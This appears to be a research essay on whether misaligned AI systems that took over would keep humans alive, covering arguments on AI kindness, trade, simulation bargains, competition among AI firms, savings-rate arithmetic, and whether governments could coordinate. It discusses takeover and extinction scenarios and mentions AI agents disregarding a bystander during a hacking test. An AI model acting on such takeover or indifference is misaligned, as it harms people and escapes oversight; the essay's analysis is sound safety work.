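In comments under Soares's post, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Sparing them would reduce its resources mainly by delaying growth, because an economy that grew as fast as it could would wreck their habitat. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He argued that when sparing humans takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against their survival will determine whether they survive.

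In a comment on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he explained why an AI might have such a preference. By "kindness" he meant respect for what existing weak creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on kindness of this sort. Their preferences are a mix of many parts, and such a mix is likely to include some kindness. AI systems learn from human writing, and their training rewards kind behavior towards humans. He saw no good reason to be confident that they would end up with less than a millionth of human kindness.

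Christiano conceded that if developers train an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will eventually stop being kind. Competition between firms could have the same effect even if no developer intended it, because the systems that gain resources also design the next ones.

Greenblatt gives rough estimates for this argument, assuming misaligned AI has already taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He also sees a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. After also allowing for stronger motives, he puts the risk of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 per cent. He calls his notes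 low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He gives several reasons why a small motive might fail. An AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be caught in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow. Or an AI might never act on the motive, just as human organisations rarely bother with small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Arnault, who would run out of money long before he had paid for every possible thing that costs $77.

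In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin doubts that industrialisation would kill people while they stood by. He argues that people would first have to lose all their power almost instantly, to an AI that cared enough to disarm them without bloodshed but not enough to mind killing billions later. He expects that people would fight desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that they would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them.

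His first requirement doesn't apply to the Production Web, where people lose control gradually during years of prosperity and nobody has to disarm them. But he is probably right that the end would be violent, as it is for the protesters in Critch and Tsimerman's story. AI systems can be indifferent to people in general and still kill those who get in the way.

### Whether the AI would care about the right thing

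Even if an AI had a little kindness, Soares doubts it would save humans. He thinks most ways of caring about the preferences of weak creatures don't keep humans around. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful wishers would survive. He argues that people are a poor model for this kind of care too, because if they met a young alien species, they would probably want to teach it friendship rather than give it what it asked for.

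Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and that they wouldn't murder the creatures they meant to help if those creatures objected. He thought a rough respect for others' wishes was enough to avoid killing everyone, even without a complete theory of what is good for them.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought that kindness towards existing creatures would not survive long reflection. An AI that thought hard about its values might see no reason to favor people already alive over better ones it could create. If it cared about anything human-like, it would care about an ideal version. Someone else in the thread offered himself as an example, saying that he hates factory farming and wishes chickens well but wouldn't mind a future without them.

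Keeping people alive requires less of an AI than giving them a good future, because it can leave them their farms and water without working out what they would want if they were wiser. Christiano's reply is therefore convincing for an AI that cares about the people who exist. It doesn't work for an AI that cares about humanity as a type, which could keep a few humans, or make new ones, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. Soares counts replacing us with improved copies as killing us, and most people would probably agree.

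Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, since humans have both. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate, but he was arguing only against the prediction that it wouldn't care about them at all.

### Trade, reputation and possible observers

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because it gains from doing so. In the notation above, *b* would then be large enough to make up for a *w* of zero.

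The usual argument for trade relies on comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky explains with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

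This arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living in Sylvania, but Freedonia might gain more by taking their land than by trading with them. After cars spread, horses could still pull carts, but many owners no longer found the work worth the price of the feed. A human worker needs land, water and sunlight, and trade protects the worker only while an AI can't gain more by using those resources in another way.

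For humans to keep selling their work, the buyer must also have no cheaper supplier. A single AI could conceivably lack something that humans make well, but in an economy of many AI firms, each new firm may undercut them. Competition among buyers could raise the price of human work, but not above the cost of the machine alternative.

Reputation could give competing AI firms a reason to treat humans well that a single dominant AI would lack. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, people can often tell when someone wants to make a deal without caring about them, and those who don't care do less well. If AI firms judged one another this way, a firm that let its human customers starve might lose partners. But a firm mainly needs to know whether its partner will keep a bargain with another firm of similar strength. The partner's treatment of people who can't retaliate is weak evidence of that,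 especially if the firm can inspect the partner's software.

An AI may also spare humans because it can't easily rule out that it lives in a simulation built to test how it treats weaker beings. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In a version Christiano described, humans who kept control of AI simulate systems that wrongly believe they have taken control, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI might also keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, in case it meets aliens who would pay for them.

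Soares thinks aliens or simulators might pay AIs to keep humans alive, but he considers relying on this a desperate plan. They might pay for endless other things, and there is no obvious reason why they would choose us. Most people also wouldn't count a stored brain scan as survival. The argument is harder to apply to many firms than to one, because a single firm that ignores possible observers can ruin the air even if other firms take those observers seriously.

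### Evidence from current models

Today's language models are mostly considerate towards the people who use them. They learn from writing that includes much human kindness, and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless. Their behaviour supports Christiano's view that AI systems will acquire at least some concern for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against inferring too much from this behaviour. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it can have many reasons to act that way, and most of them don't indicate how it would use great power.

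The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can disregard a bystander's interests in pursuit of a goal. But breaking into computers is part of a cybersecurity test, and nobody's life depended on what the agents did. We can't infer from their behavior what they would have done if the bystander had been about to starve.

Levin draws a different lesson from recent failures. His general impression is that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona and are not calmly pursuing a goal. If future systems fail in the same way, an estimate of how much they care and what they would give up by being kind may not predict what they do.

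The quantity that matters is *w*, how much a system would actually give up for human survival. A model can call human life precious without giving anything up. Yudkowsky points out that a person who seems unambitious might still want to rule the universe, since nobody has offered them the chance. Similarly, a system that seems kind might still have a low *w* if it has never had to choose between human survival and its own growth. Even a good measurement of *w* today could be out of date after several rounds of training for a more competitive market.

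### One rescuer or one spoiler

Most of this debate is about one dominant AI, or several that act together. A commenter on Soares's post objected that writing "the AI" takes this for granted. Others replied that the number of AIs might not matter, because several could agree to divide the world among themselves and exclude humans. One compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

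Soares's argument about resources also applies to competing AI firms, since any firm indifferent to human survival can profit from burning or paving over what people need. Christiano's argument that an AI would lose little by sparing people applies less well, because a lone AI can wait a month and lose almost nothing, but a firm that waits may lose market share to a rival. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

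Having many AI systems also makes it more likely that at least one cares about human survival, and that at least one does not. Suppose a firm with some concern for people buys farmland and grows food for them. If it is rich enough to keep the land and the other firms respect its ownership, it can feed people even if no other firm cares about them. Adding more firms therefore makes it more likely that someone will feed people.

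Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), gives a related reason to prefer many AIs. If one of them tried to exterminate humanity, others might stop it to keep it from gaining an advantage over them. This could help protect the reserve from a deliberate attack, but it helps much less against extinction as a side effect, because then no firm makes an attempt that its rivals could notice and block.

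All firms share the same air. If a single careless firm can make it unbreathable, people survive only if every firm is careful, and each additional firm adds to the risk. Greenblatt makes this point about growth in general, arguing that if even some AI systems want to expand quickly, expansion will happen unless they all reach an agreement or the others fight them. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about ambition. If one company stopped at an easygoing AI, a competitor would build a more driven one because it would earn more.

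People need both food and air, so the two cases must be combined. Suppose that each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a rescuer, which will maintain a reserve, a 10 per cent chance of being a spoiler, which will ruin the air, and an 80 per cent chance of being neither. These figures are invented to illustrate how the number of systems matters. With *n* systems, the chance of having at least one rescuer and no spoiler is 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. The first term is the chance that there is no spoiler, and the second is the chance that there is neither a spoiler nor a rescuer.

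| Number of systems | At least one rescuer | No spoiler | Rescuer and no spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 53% | 27% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Going from one AI system to six improves people's chances of survival, because the thing they are most likely to lack is a system that will rescue them. Beyond six, extra systems do more harm than good. With fifty, it is almost certain that at least one will grow food for people but that people will be unable to breathe.

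The calculation treats the systems as independent, but they may not be. If all fifty firms run copies of one model, the copies will probably share the same attitude to humans, and the odds are closer to those for a single system. A rescuer could also protect the people inside its reserve from the spoiler if it could seal the reserve and make its own air.

One firm among thousands may be far too small to ruin the atmosphere by itself, so the damage depends on how much of the economy the careless firms control together. If the air can absorb their pollution until they make up half of all industry, and only a tenth of firms are careless, people are safe, however many firms there are, as long as the careless ones don't outgrow the careful ones.

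## Competition and the cost of keeping humans alive

Firms that neglect people will outgrow firms that look after them only if looking after people costs enough to slow a firm's growth. Most versions of the extinction story assume that it does. A firm or state that spends on people has less left to invest, so it grows more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them, and the rival eventually owns almost everything.

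Economists have long reasoned that, in simple models where all firms have the same technology and prices stay fixed, the firms that make and reinvest the largest profits end up with most of the market. Critch extends this reasoning to values. He thinks entities that use resources only to acquire more tend to beat entities that also want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children.

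A careful firm that loses out to its competitors may still be able to feed people. If it goes bankrupt or a stronger rival seizes its property, it can't help anyone. But if it only grows more slowly than the rest, it can own a smaller share of a much larger economy and still be richer than ever. For everyone to die, careful firms must lose the means to keep people alive, and their share of the economy can fall without that happening.

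### How indifference could spread between societies

In Critch's story about two countries, one copies the other's production-minded faction. He thinks this copying would often look like sensible investment. People who care about humanity want influence over the future, so they put their money where it grows fastest, which may be in the faction's firms. Each investment makes the faction bigger. The faction also has a reason to persuade others that it will never take over.

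Christiano agreed that a faction with the best returns would attract everyone's money, but this didn't tell him how it came to have them.

Critch's answer draws on Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai notes that companies stop growing at some size. Employees want different things, so firms spend money on monitoring and incentives, and these costs rise faster than the number of employees. If copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work) filled every job and all served the same person, most of these costs would vanish and the company could become enormous.

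One of the gains Dai has in mind comes from merging monopolies. Suppose that one monopoly makes engines for $20 each, and another turns each engine into a mining robot at no further cost. To sell *Q* robots, the robot maker must set a price of 100 − *Q* dollars. The engine maker earns the most by charging $60 per engine. The robot maker then sells 20 robots at $80 each, so the engine maker earns $800 and the robot maker earns $400. If they merge, the engine division can supply engines at cost, and the merged firm sells 40 robots at $60 each and earns $1,600.

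Dai suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refuse. Critch takes the general point to be that groups with unified values coordinate better than those with mixed values. He expects the production-minded parts of rival societies to cooperate well because production is a simple aim that firms in different countries can easily share, while human values are complicated and vary between cultures.

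The same example illustrates Christiano's objection that competition removes firms that give away their gains. Suppose the engine maker cares only about the number of robots in the world and sells its engines for $20 without merging. The robot maker then earns the whole $1,600, and the engine maker earns nothing and can't expand.

The two monopolies could also make the kind of deal Critch had in mind, which benefits both. The engine maker could sell at cost in return for a fixed fee between $800 and $1,200. But two firms that spend their profits on feeding people could sign the same contract.

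Dai's argument about a whole country under one AGI avoids this objection because the country has only one owner, but it is less useful for explaining extinction in a multipolar world. Rival countries with AI of similar quality can reorganise in the same way. If only one country can, it may come to dominate the others, which would be a takeover rather than a side effect of competition. A group can also unite around keeping people alive, one of the few aims that most human societies already share.

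### How fast a careful saver falls behind

Even without any advantage in bargaining, indifferent owners would have more money to invest. Christiano argued that this advantage works very slowly.

Let *s* be the fraction of income that one owner saves, and *S* the average for the whole economy. Suppose that all income comes from capital, that capital earns the same return *r* for everyone, and that owners reinvest what they save. The owner's wealth then grows at the rate *rs*, while the economy grows at the rate *rS*. By the time the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the owner's wealth has grown by a factor of G^(s/S). Dividing this by *G* gives the change in the owner's share of the economy:

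new share ÷ old share = G^(s/S − 1)

In Christiano's example, the average owner saves 99 per cent, a more generous owner saves 95 per cent, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. By the formula, the generous owner's share falls to 0.69 of its starting value. This 31 per cent fall is smaller than Christiano's estimate of "about half", which favours his argument. The generous owner would lose half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

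Owners who save much less do far worse. The table keeps the average at 99 per cent and growth at 10,000-fold.

| Owner's savings rate | Part of original share kept | Growth in owner's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

An owner who spends half of every year's income on people loses almost all influence over the economy, but still ends up about a hundred times richer than at the start and can afford to feed people. The danger is that the owners of the other 99 per cent of the economy could use the land and air in ways that kill people, or take the first owner's share by force.

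Saving rates do differ by this much. Harvard Magazine (2022) reports that top earners in the United States save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than the bottom 90 per cent. Under the formula, an owner who saves 10 points less than an average of 99 per cent would keep 39 per cent of their original share, and one who saves 20 points less would keep 16 per cent.

An owner's loss depends more on the ratio between the two saving rates than on the gap between them. Christiano's average of 99 per cent describes a mature machine economy that reinvests nearly everything. If the average were 25 per cent, closer to what the world invests today, an owner who saved 21 per cent would lose 31 per cent of the original share during a single tenfold expansion. Saving four points less than average therefore reduces an owner's share more early on than in the mature economy. The formula fits the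 present economy only loosely, because much of today's growth comes from labour and better technology.

In the past, returns on capital also tended to fall as people saved more, while wages rose. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a worker with two hands, who gets little from a third hammer. Robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are. Trammell and Patel conclude that after full automation, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever saves most and invests for the long run, unless governments tax capital heavily or shocks such as wars keep breaking up fortunes.

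Trammell and Patel also give reasons to doubt that everyone will earn the same return. Large investors can hire better managers and buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. AI might narrow the gap in returns by pooling small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will close completely.

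Lower returns reduce an owner's share in the same way as lower savings. If Christiano's generous owner also earned returns a tenth below everyone else's, the share kept would drop from 69 to 28 per cent. As a rule of thumb for both causes, an owner whose wealth grows 10 per cent more slowly than the economy loses half of the original share after the economy doubles ten times, and one whose wealth grows 20 per cent more slowly loses half after five doublings. In general, the number of doublings needed to halve the share is 1 divided by the slowdown.

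### Values are cheaper to carry than people

Christiano supported his claim that caring requires little sacrifice by citing an argument Carl Shulman had made years earlier about space colonisation. Shulman imagined two civilisations that set out at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible.

Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could copy the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, their probes would only need to carry some extra instructions. He guessed that these might slow the probes by a trillionth, leaving the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. If space were unlimited, even this lag would eventually be fatal. But because the universe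 is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies can be reached, and the race would end before so small a handicap could matter.

The Eudaimonians succeed by waiting, but people on Earth can't go without food for several decades of industrial growth. An AI firm could store the plans for a human society using almost no resources and build one later, but everyone alive now would be dead by then. Shulman's argument shows that competition needn't erode an AI system's aims, but it leaves open whether a firm can keep existing people alive and still compete.

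Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes between who does the work, whose concern motivates it, and whom that concern is for. When you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, the concern behind it is yours, and the children are what you care about. AI systems could do all the work in the economy out of concern for humans, and do it as efficiently as any rival's AI systems, but the humans would still need food and protection. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" among the possible weaknesses of good values in a competition.

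### The price of feeding people

A firm that wants to keep people alive has to supply them with food and shelter and leave the planet habitable. Economic growth makes the supplies easier to afford, but it may not do the same for keeping the planet habitable.

Suppose that food, clean water, housing and basic medicine cost $2,000 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that comes to $16 trillion, or about 13 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. If the total cost stays the same, its share of output falls to 1.3 per cent after tenfold growth and to 0.0013 per cent after 10,000-fold growth. Giving everyone $20,000 a year would cost more than the world now produces, but only 0.013 per cent of output after 10,000-fold growth.

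A fixed bill also harms a competitor less than giving up a fixed percentage of income. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a study of investors who learn at different speeds, shows that relative wealth depends on the sum of all past differences in growth. If the difference stays the same, the slower investor's share shrinks exponentially towards zero. A fixed food bill slows a firm less and less as the firm gets richer, so the sum stops rising and the firm's share stops shrinking.

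Suppose that half the firms in today's economy pay for everyone's food, the other half pay nothing, and all firms reinvest whatever income they have left. The paying firms start with an income of $60 trillion, and the food bill takes 27 per cent of it. In the long run they end up 27 per cent smaller than the other half and fall no further behind. That is a serious loss, but they can still easily afford to keep paying.

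Suppose only a tenth of firms are willing to pay to keep humans alive. Their combined income is $12 trillion and the bill is $16 trillion, so they go bankrupt and nobody is fed. If the same tenth starts paying after the economy has grown tenfold, the bill takes 13 per cent of their income. Whether these firms survive therefore depends on how many there are and how much the economy has grown by the time people can no longer support themselves.

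These figures hold only if $2,000 continues to buy the same food. It might not, because growing food takes land and other firms may want that land for something else.

### The price of a habitable planet

Keeping the Earth habitable costs the output that firms give up by not using its land and energy in the most profitable way. Trammell says the price of a typical American house still buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but thinks land may become far more valuable if firms start covering the world with solar panels and robot factories. Landowners would then give up more income by leaving fields to farmers.

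Factories can make more of most things that people buy, so how much of them an owner can buy depends on the owner's absolute wealth. The supply of land is nearly fixed, so how much land an owner can buy depends on the owner's share of the economy. The owner in the table who saves 50 per cent becomes 105 times richer, but if land prices rise as fast as the economy, 10,000-fold, this owner can buy only about 1 per cent as much land as before. People who already own their farms are safer because they only have to refuse to sell, not outbid anyone, though this protects them only for as long as their neighbours respect property.

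A firm that leaves a tenth of its land to people might produce a tenth less than it could, however productive the rest becomes. If this also slows its growth by a tenth, its share halves by the time its rivals have doubled in size ten times. Unlike the cost of food, this burden doesn't shrink as the firm gets richer, and the firm keeps losing share until growth reaches physical limits.

Firms could instead expand more slowly for a while, to give people time to adapt or move somewhere protected. In an economy that doubles every year, the one-month delay that Christiano guessed would leave a competing firm 6 per cent smaller than it would have been. If the economy doubled every month, the same delay would leave the firm 50 per cent smaller. In both cases the loss happens once, and the firm can then grow as fast as its rivals.

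Because all firms share the same air, each firm that cuts its pollution bears the whole cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Carlsmith distinguishes two situations that look alike. In one, every competitor would prefer clean air and pollutes only because the others do. All of them would gain from an agreement, and a law that made everyone pay for cleaner air would remove the disadvantage of polluting less, if someone could enforce it. In the other, some competitors, like Shulman's Locusts, want expansion for its own sake. They have no reason to sign an agreement, so the others would have to restrain them. Critch's boards, which all wish the other boards would slow down, are in the first situation. The successionists he worries about may be closer to the second.

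### Whether the early disadvantage is small

Critch agrees with Christiano that supporting humans would cost almost nothing in the long run, but disagrees about the early years, when several AI-driven economies are growing fast and none is yet much richer than today's. He thinks that firms which ignore human values will gain many advantages in this period, each too small for regulators to notice but large in total.

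Paying for people's food can bankrupt a small group of careful firms if they have to start early. But people won't lose all their income at once. If the economy has already grown tenfold by the time firms stop needing human workers and customers, a much smaller group could afford to take over the food bill.

Small advantages also take a long time to add up. If looking after people slows a firm's growth by 1 per cent, the firm loses half its share after a hundred doublings, and no economy on a single planet can double that many times. For Critch to be right, the slowdown has to be closer to 10 or 20 per cent.

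Human oversight might cost that much. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, needs about a fifth more computing power. If this raised a firm's total costs by a fifth and cut its growth by a sixth, the firm would lose half its share in six doublings. The true cost increase is probably smaller, since firms pay for many things besides computing, and monitoring may get cheaper.

The cost of keeping AI systems under control is separate from the cost of keeping humans alive, since a firm would have to pay it even if it spent nothing on food or clean air. Carlsmith calls the extra cost of getting an AI to pursue the right aims an "alignment tax", and distinguishes it from any handicap that comes from the aims themselves. Christiano thinks this tax is the main disadvantage for firms that care about humans, and that work on alignment is the easiest way to reduce it. He and Critch had already argued over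 whether firms that avoid this cost end up with systems that drift away from their owners' aims.

Christiano also pointed out that taxes already take far more from heavy savers than the savings gap would. Low-tax countries might gain on the others, but he expected this to happen even more slowly, and wars typically transfer much more property. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through war between blocs with different savings rates, or through a race into space without secure property rights.

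To settle the dispute, someone would have to measure how much more slowly automated firms grow when they look after people. Once an industry has enough highly automated firms, economists could compare those that wait for human approval or pay heavily towards public support with similar firms that do neither. A gap of about 1 per cent would show that Christiano was right. A gap of 20 per cent would favour Critch if it lasted through several doublings, but not if the firms that look after people soon found cheaper ways to do so. The share of the economy willing to pay for people's food when wages disappeared would also matter.

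Critch's argument about rival societies needs separate evidence because it concerns where people invest. For it to hold, investors who say they care about humanity would have to keep moving their money into firms that don't, and countries that protect people would have to relax their rules to win that money back.

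## Absence of an authority able to stop the process

In Critch's story about company boards, every board would slow down if the others did. Someone with authority over all of them could make them slow down together, and a firm could then pay to keep people alive without falling behind its rivals. The extinction story assumes that no state, treaty body or coalition has this authority, or that one gains it too late.

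To stop the process, an authority would have to notice that industry is making the Earth less habitable while there is still time to act, agree on a limit, and make every large producer keep to it. It wouldn't have to run the economy. Small producers matter less, as long as they stay small. Producers with 1 per cent of world industry would have to double in size more than six times to match what the other 99 per cent has today. At one doubling a year, everyone else would have more than six years to stop them.

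A world government could do all this, but none exists, and one strong enough to overrule the United States and China would end the multipolar world the scenario assumes. A treaty among a few powers would keep that world intact. Each government would police its own companies and need a way to check that the others did the same. Domestic law could be enough without a treaty if every leading state passed strict rules for its own reasons, though each would worry about losing industry to the others. Unlike Critch's boards, governments can also seize property, keep a product out of the country, and lift the antitrust rules that help prevent the boards from making a deal.

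### Why great powers might act in time

Carl Shulman made the main argument that an authority able to stop the process would appear, in the 2021 comments under Critch's post. He first argued that only a few governments would have to agree. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. That is about 42 per cent, but he seems to have adjusted only the world total for price differences between countries. Without that adjustment, world output was below $100 trillion, and these countries produced more than half of it. Their share of the AI and computing industries was larger still.

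These states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman therefore expected them to act if they knew what was coming, and he thought AI would tell them. His argument requires only modest alignment, enough that a government's own AI doesn't blatantly lie about an approaching extermination. That AI would warn leaders that war, or a country that lets AI firms do as they like, could kill everyone, including them.

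Within a country, these advisers would help the government detect and suppress any AI company or AI product that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Shulman thought they were few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large cost while staying ahead of smaller countries.

Critch asked whether this ruled out a race to the bottom between American and Chinese cultures, which he gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Shulman replied that the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to imagine firms and boards unknowingly causing extinction through competition while everyone's AI was honest with them.

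He allowed an exception if AI enabled tiny firms and countries to match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could block them. An agreement among a few governments would then no longer cover all the powerful actors.

Great powers can most easily keep small actors small by controlling advanced chips, which only a few companies make. US attempts to keep these chips from China give some idea of how well this works. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. American officials investigated it for months before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, and restricted its access to US technology only in November 2026. That month the Commerce Department also moved against a loophole that had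 let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, will now require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

Controls with leaks like these can delay a rival but probably can't stop a determined one. They also stop working once automated firms can make their own chips, so governments would have to use them before then.

### Harm that never sets off an alarm

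In Shulman's account, leaders act because they see death approaching. Critch offered a direct contrast in his story about two countries, where nothing alarms either government until the production-minded faction is too strong for its own leaders to suppress.

Leaders who only compare this year with last year would miss a gradual change, but a good adviser would project the trend forward. An uncertain forecast is harder to act on. Suppose the adviser honestly reports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in thirty years, and says that preventing it would mean giving up a tenth of economic growth from now on. A government facing an election or a hostile neighbour might still decide to wait.

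Leaders may also have to act against something their citizens like. In version 1d of the Production Web, a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the automated trading organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and they run news sites that present the new economy favourably. Some religious leaders call it a miracle. Governments respond more slowly and with less coordination than they would to a pandemic, because the organisations appear to be doing good.

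In Version 1c, governments also compete with each other. Countries with laxer reporting rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

This race works only if companies can move abroad and still sell to the countries they left. A large country can prevent that. In November 2026 President Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants to keep the industry at home rather than restrain it, but a government that can stop companies from leaving can also regulate them without driving them out. Such a government has much less power over a rival country's companies, so the United States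 and China would still need to reach some understanding.

Countries also do not always compete by lowering standards. Critch himself cites policy research finding that industries have also raced to the top and to the middle. He supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal that private regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks, which might let regulation keep up with technology that nobody develops centrally.

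### Loyal advisers who are wrong

Shulman's advisers must be competent as well as honest. In one commenter's scenario, leaders trust military systems that are loyal but incompetent. Each side's systems threaten to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about the threats and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the threats. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide their systems are still their best hope, and the fighting continues until humanity is extinct or civilisation can't recover.

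Shulman answered that leaders wouldn't delegate so completely to systems that forecast so badly. His answer still allows for bargaining to fail and lead to mutual destruction, but he thought that on average this shouldn't come as a surprise.

The commenter was less sure. Rivalry may tempt leaders to deploy the systems before anyone has tested them properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders do judge their systems well, that may be because researchers have built realistic simulations to test how AI systems behave in a conflict. Critch wants more people to do this kind of work. Shulman thought aligned systems could do this work themselves once they were clever enough, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the humans developing AI.

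The story is also relevant to extinction as a side effect, because the same advisers would be forecasting harvests and water supplies. However, leaders would have more time to replace them if they were wrong.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the military problem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that a human should always be involved in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

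Such a rule would forbid the version of Critch's Flash War in which computers launch the weapons themselves, but it wouldn't prevent one in which officers have orders to retaliate and a faulty system signals that an attack has begun. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

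### Nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone layer

Shulman thought that great powers facing extinction would behave as they have with nuclear weapons, not as they have with climate change. Another commenter also treated nuclear weapons as the optimistic comparison and climate change as the pessimistic one. This commenter thought it unrealistic that states would deploy transformative AI after a series of worsening accidents. It seemed as unrealistic to the commenter as a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a temporary advantage, and so destroyed each other in the 1950s.

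The commenter also saw the many nuclear near misses as a sign that something strongly pushes states away from the worst outcome. The near misses could equally reflect luck, because nobody would be around to discuss them if one had led to that outcome.

The nuclear comparison fits the number of governments involved and what their leaders stand to lose, but it fits the required action less well. A country can refrain from launching nuclear weapons every day without giving up anything it needs. Governments have found it much harder to agree on joint limits. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reports. To keep the Earth habitable, states would have to stop doing something that makes them richer and stronger, and not start again while rivals were tempted to.

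The harm would also be more like that of climate change. No single factory kills anyone, the damage adds up over years, and each country receives all the profit from its own industry but only part of the harm. Good forecasts of climate change haven't been enough to stop it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, published its first report in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. But the leaders who negotiate over climate don't expect to die from it, and Shulman could fairly answer that they would have moved faster if they did.

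A slow loss of habitability would therefore probably look like climate change at first and like a nuclear threat near the end. By then, stopping the companies might cause a famine. Shulman's argument works if leaders become frightened early enough to stop the companies without causing one, which depends on how far ahead they trust their advisers' forecasts.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent for gradual damage. Governments agreed to limit the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Few companies made these gases, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018, atmospheric measurements showed that someone was producing a banned gas again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

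The protocol shows that states can detect slow damage to the planet, agree on a limit and enforce it. But it restricted a small group of products, while limits on land, water and energy would restrict most of an automated economy. The protocol is a good guide if Christiano is right that such limits would cost growing firms very little, but climate policy is probably a better one if they would cut a country's growth by a tenth.

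### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

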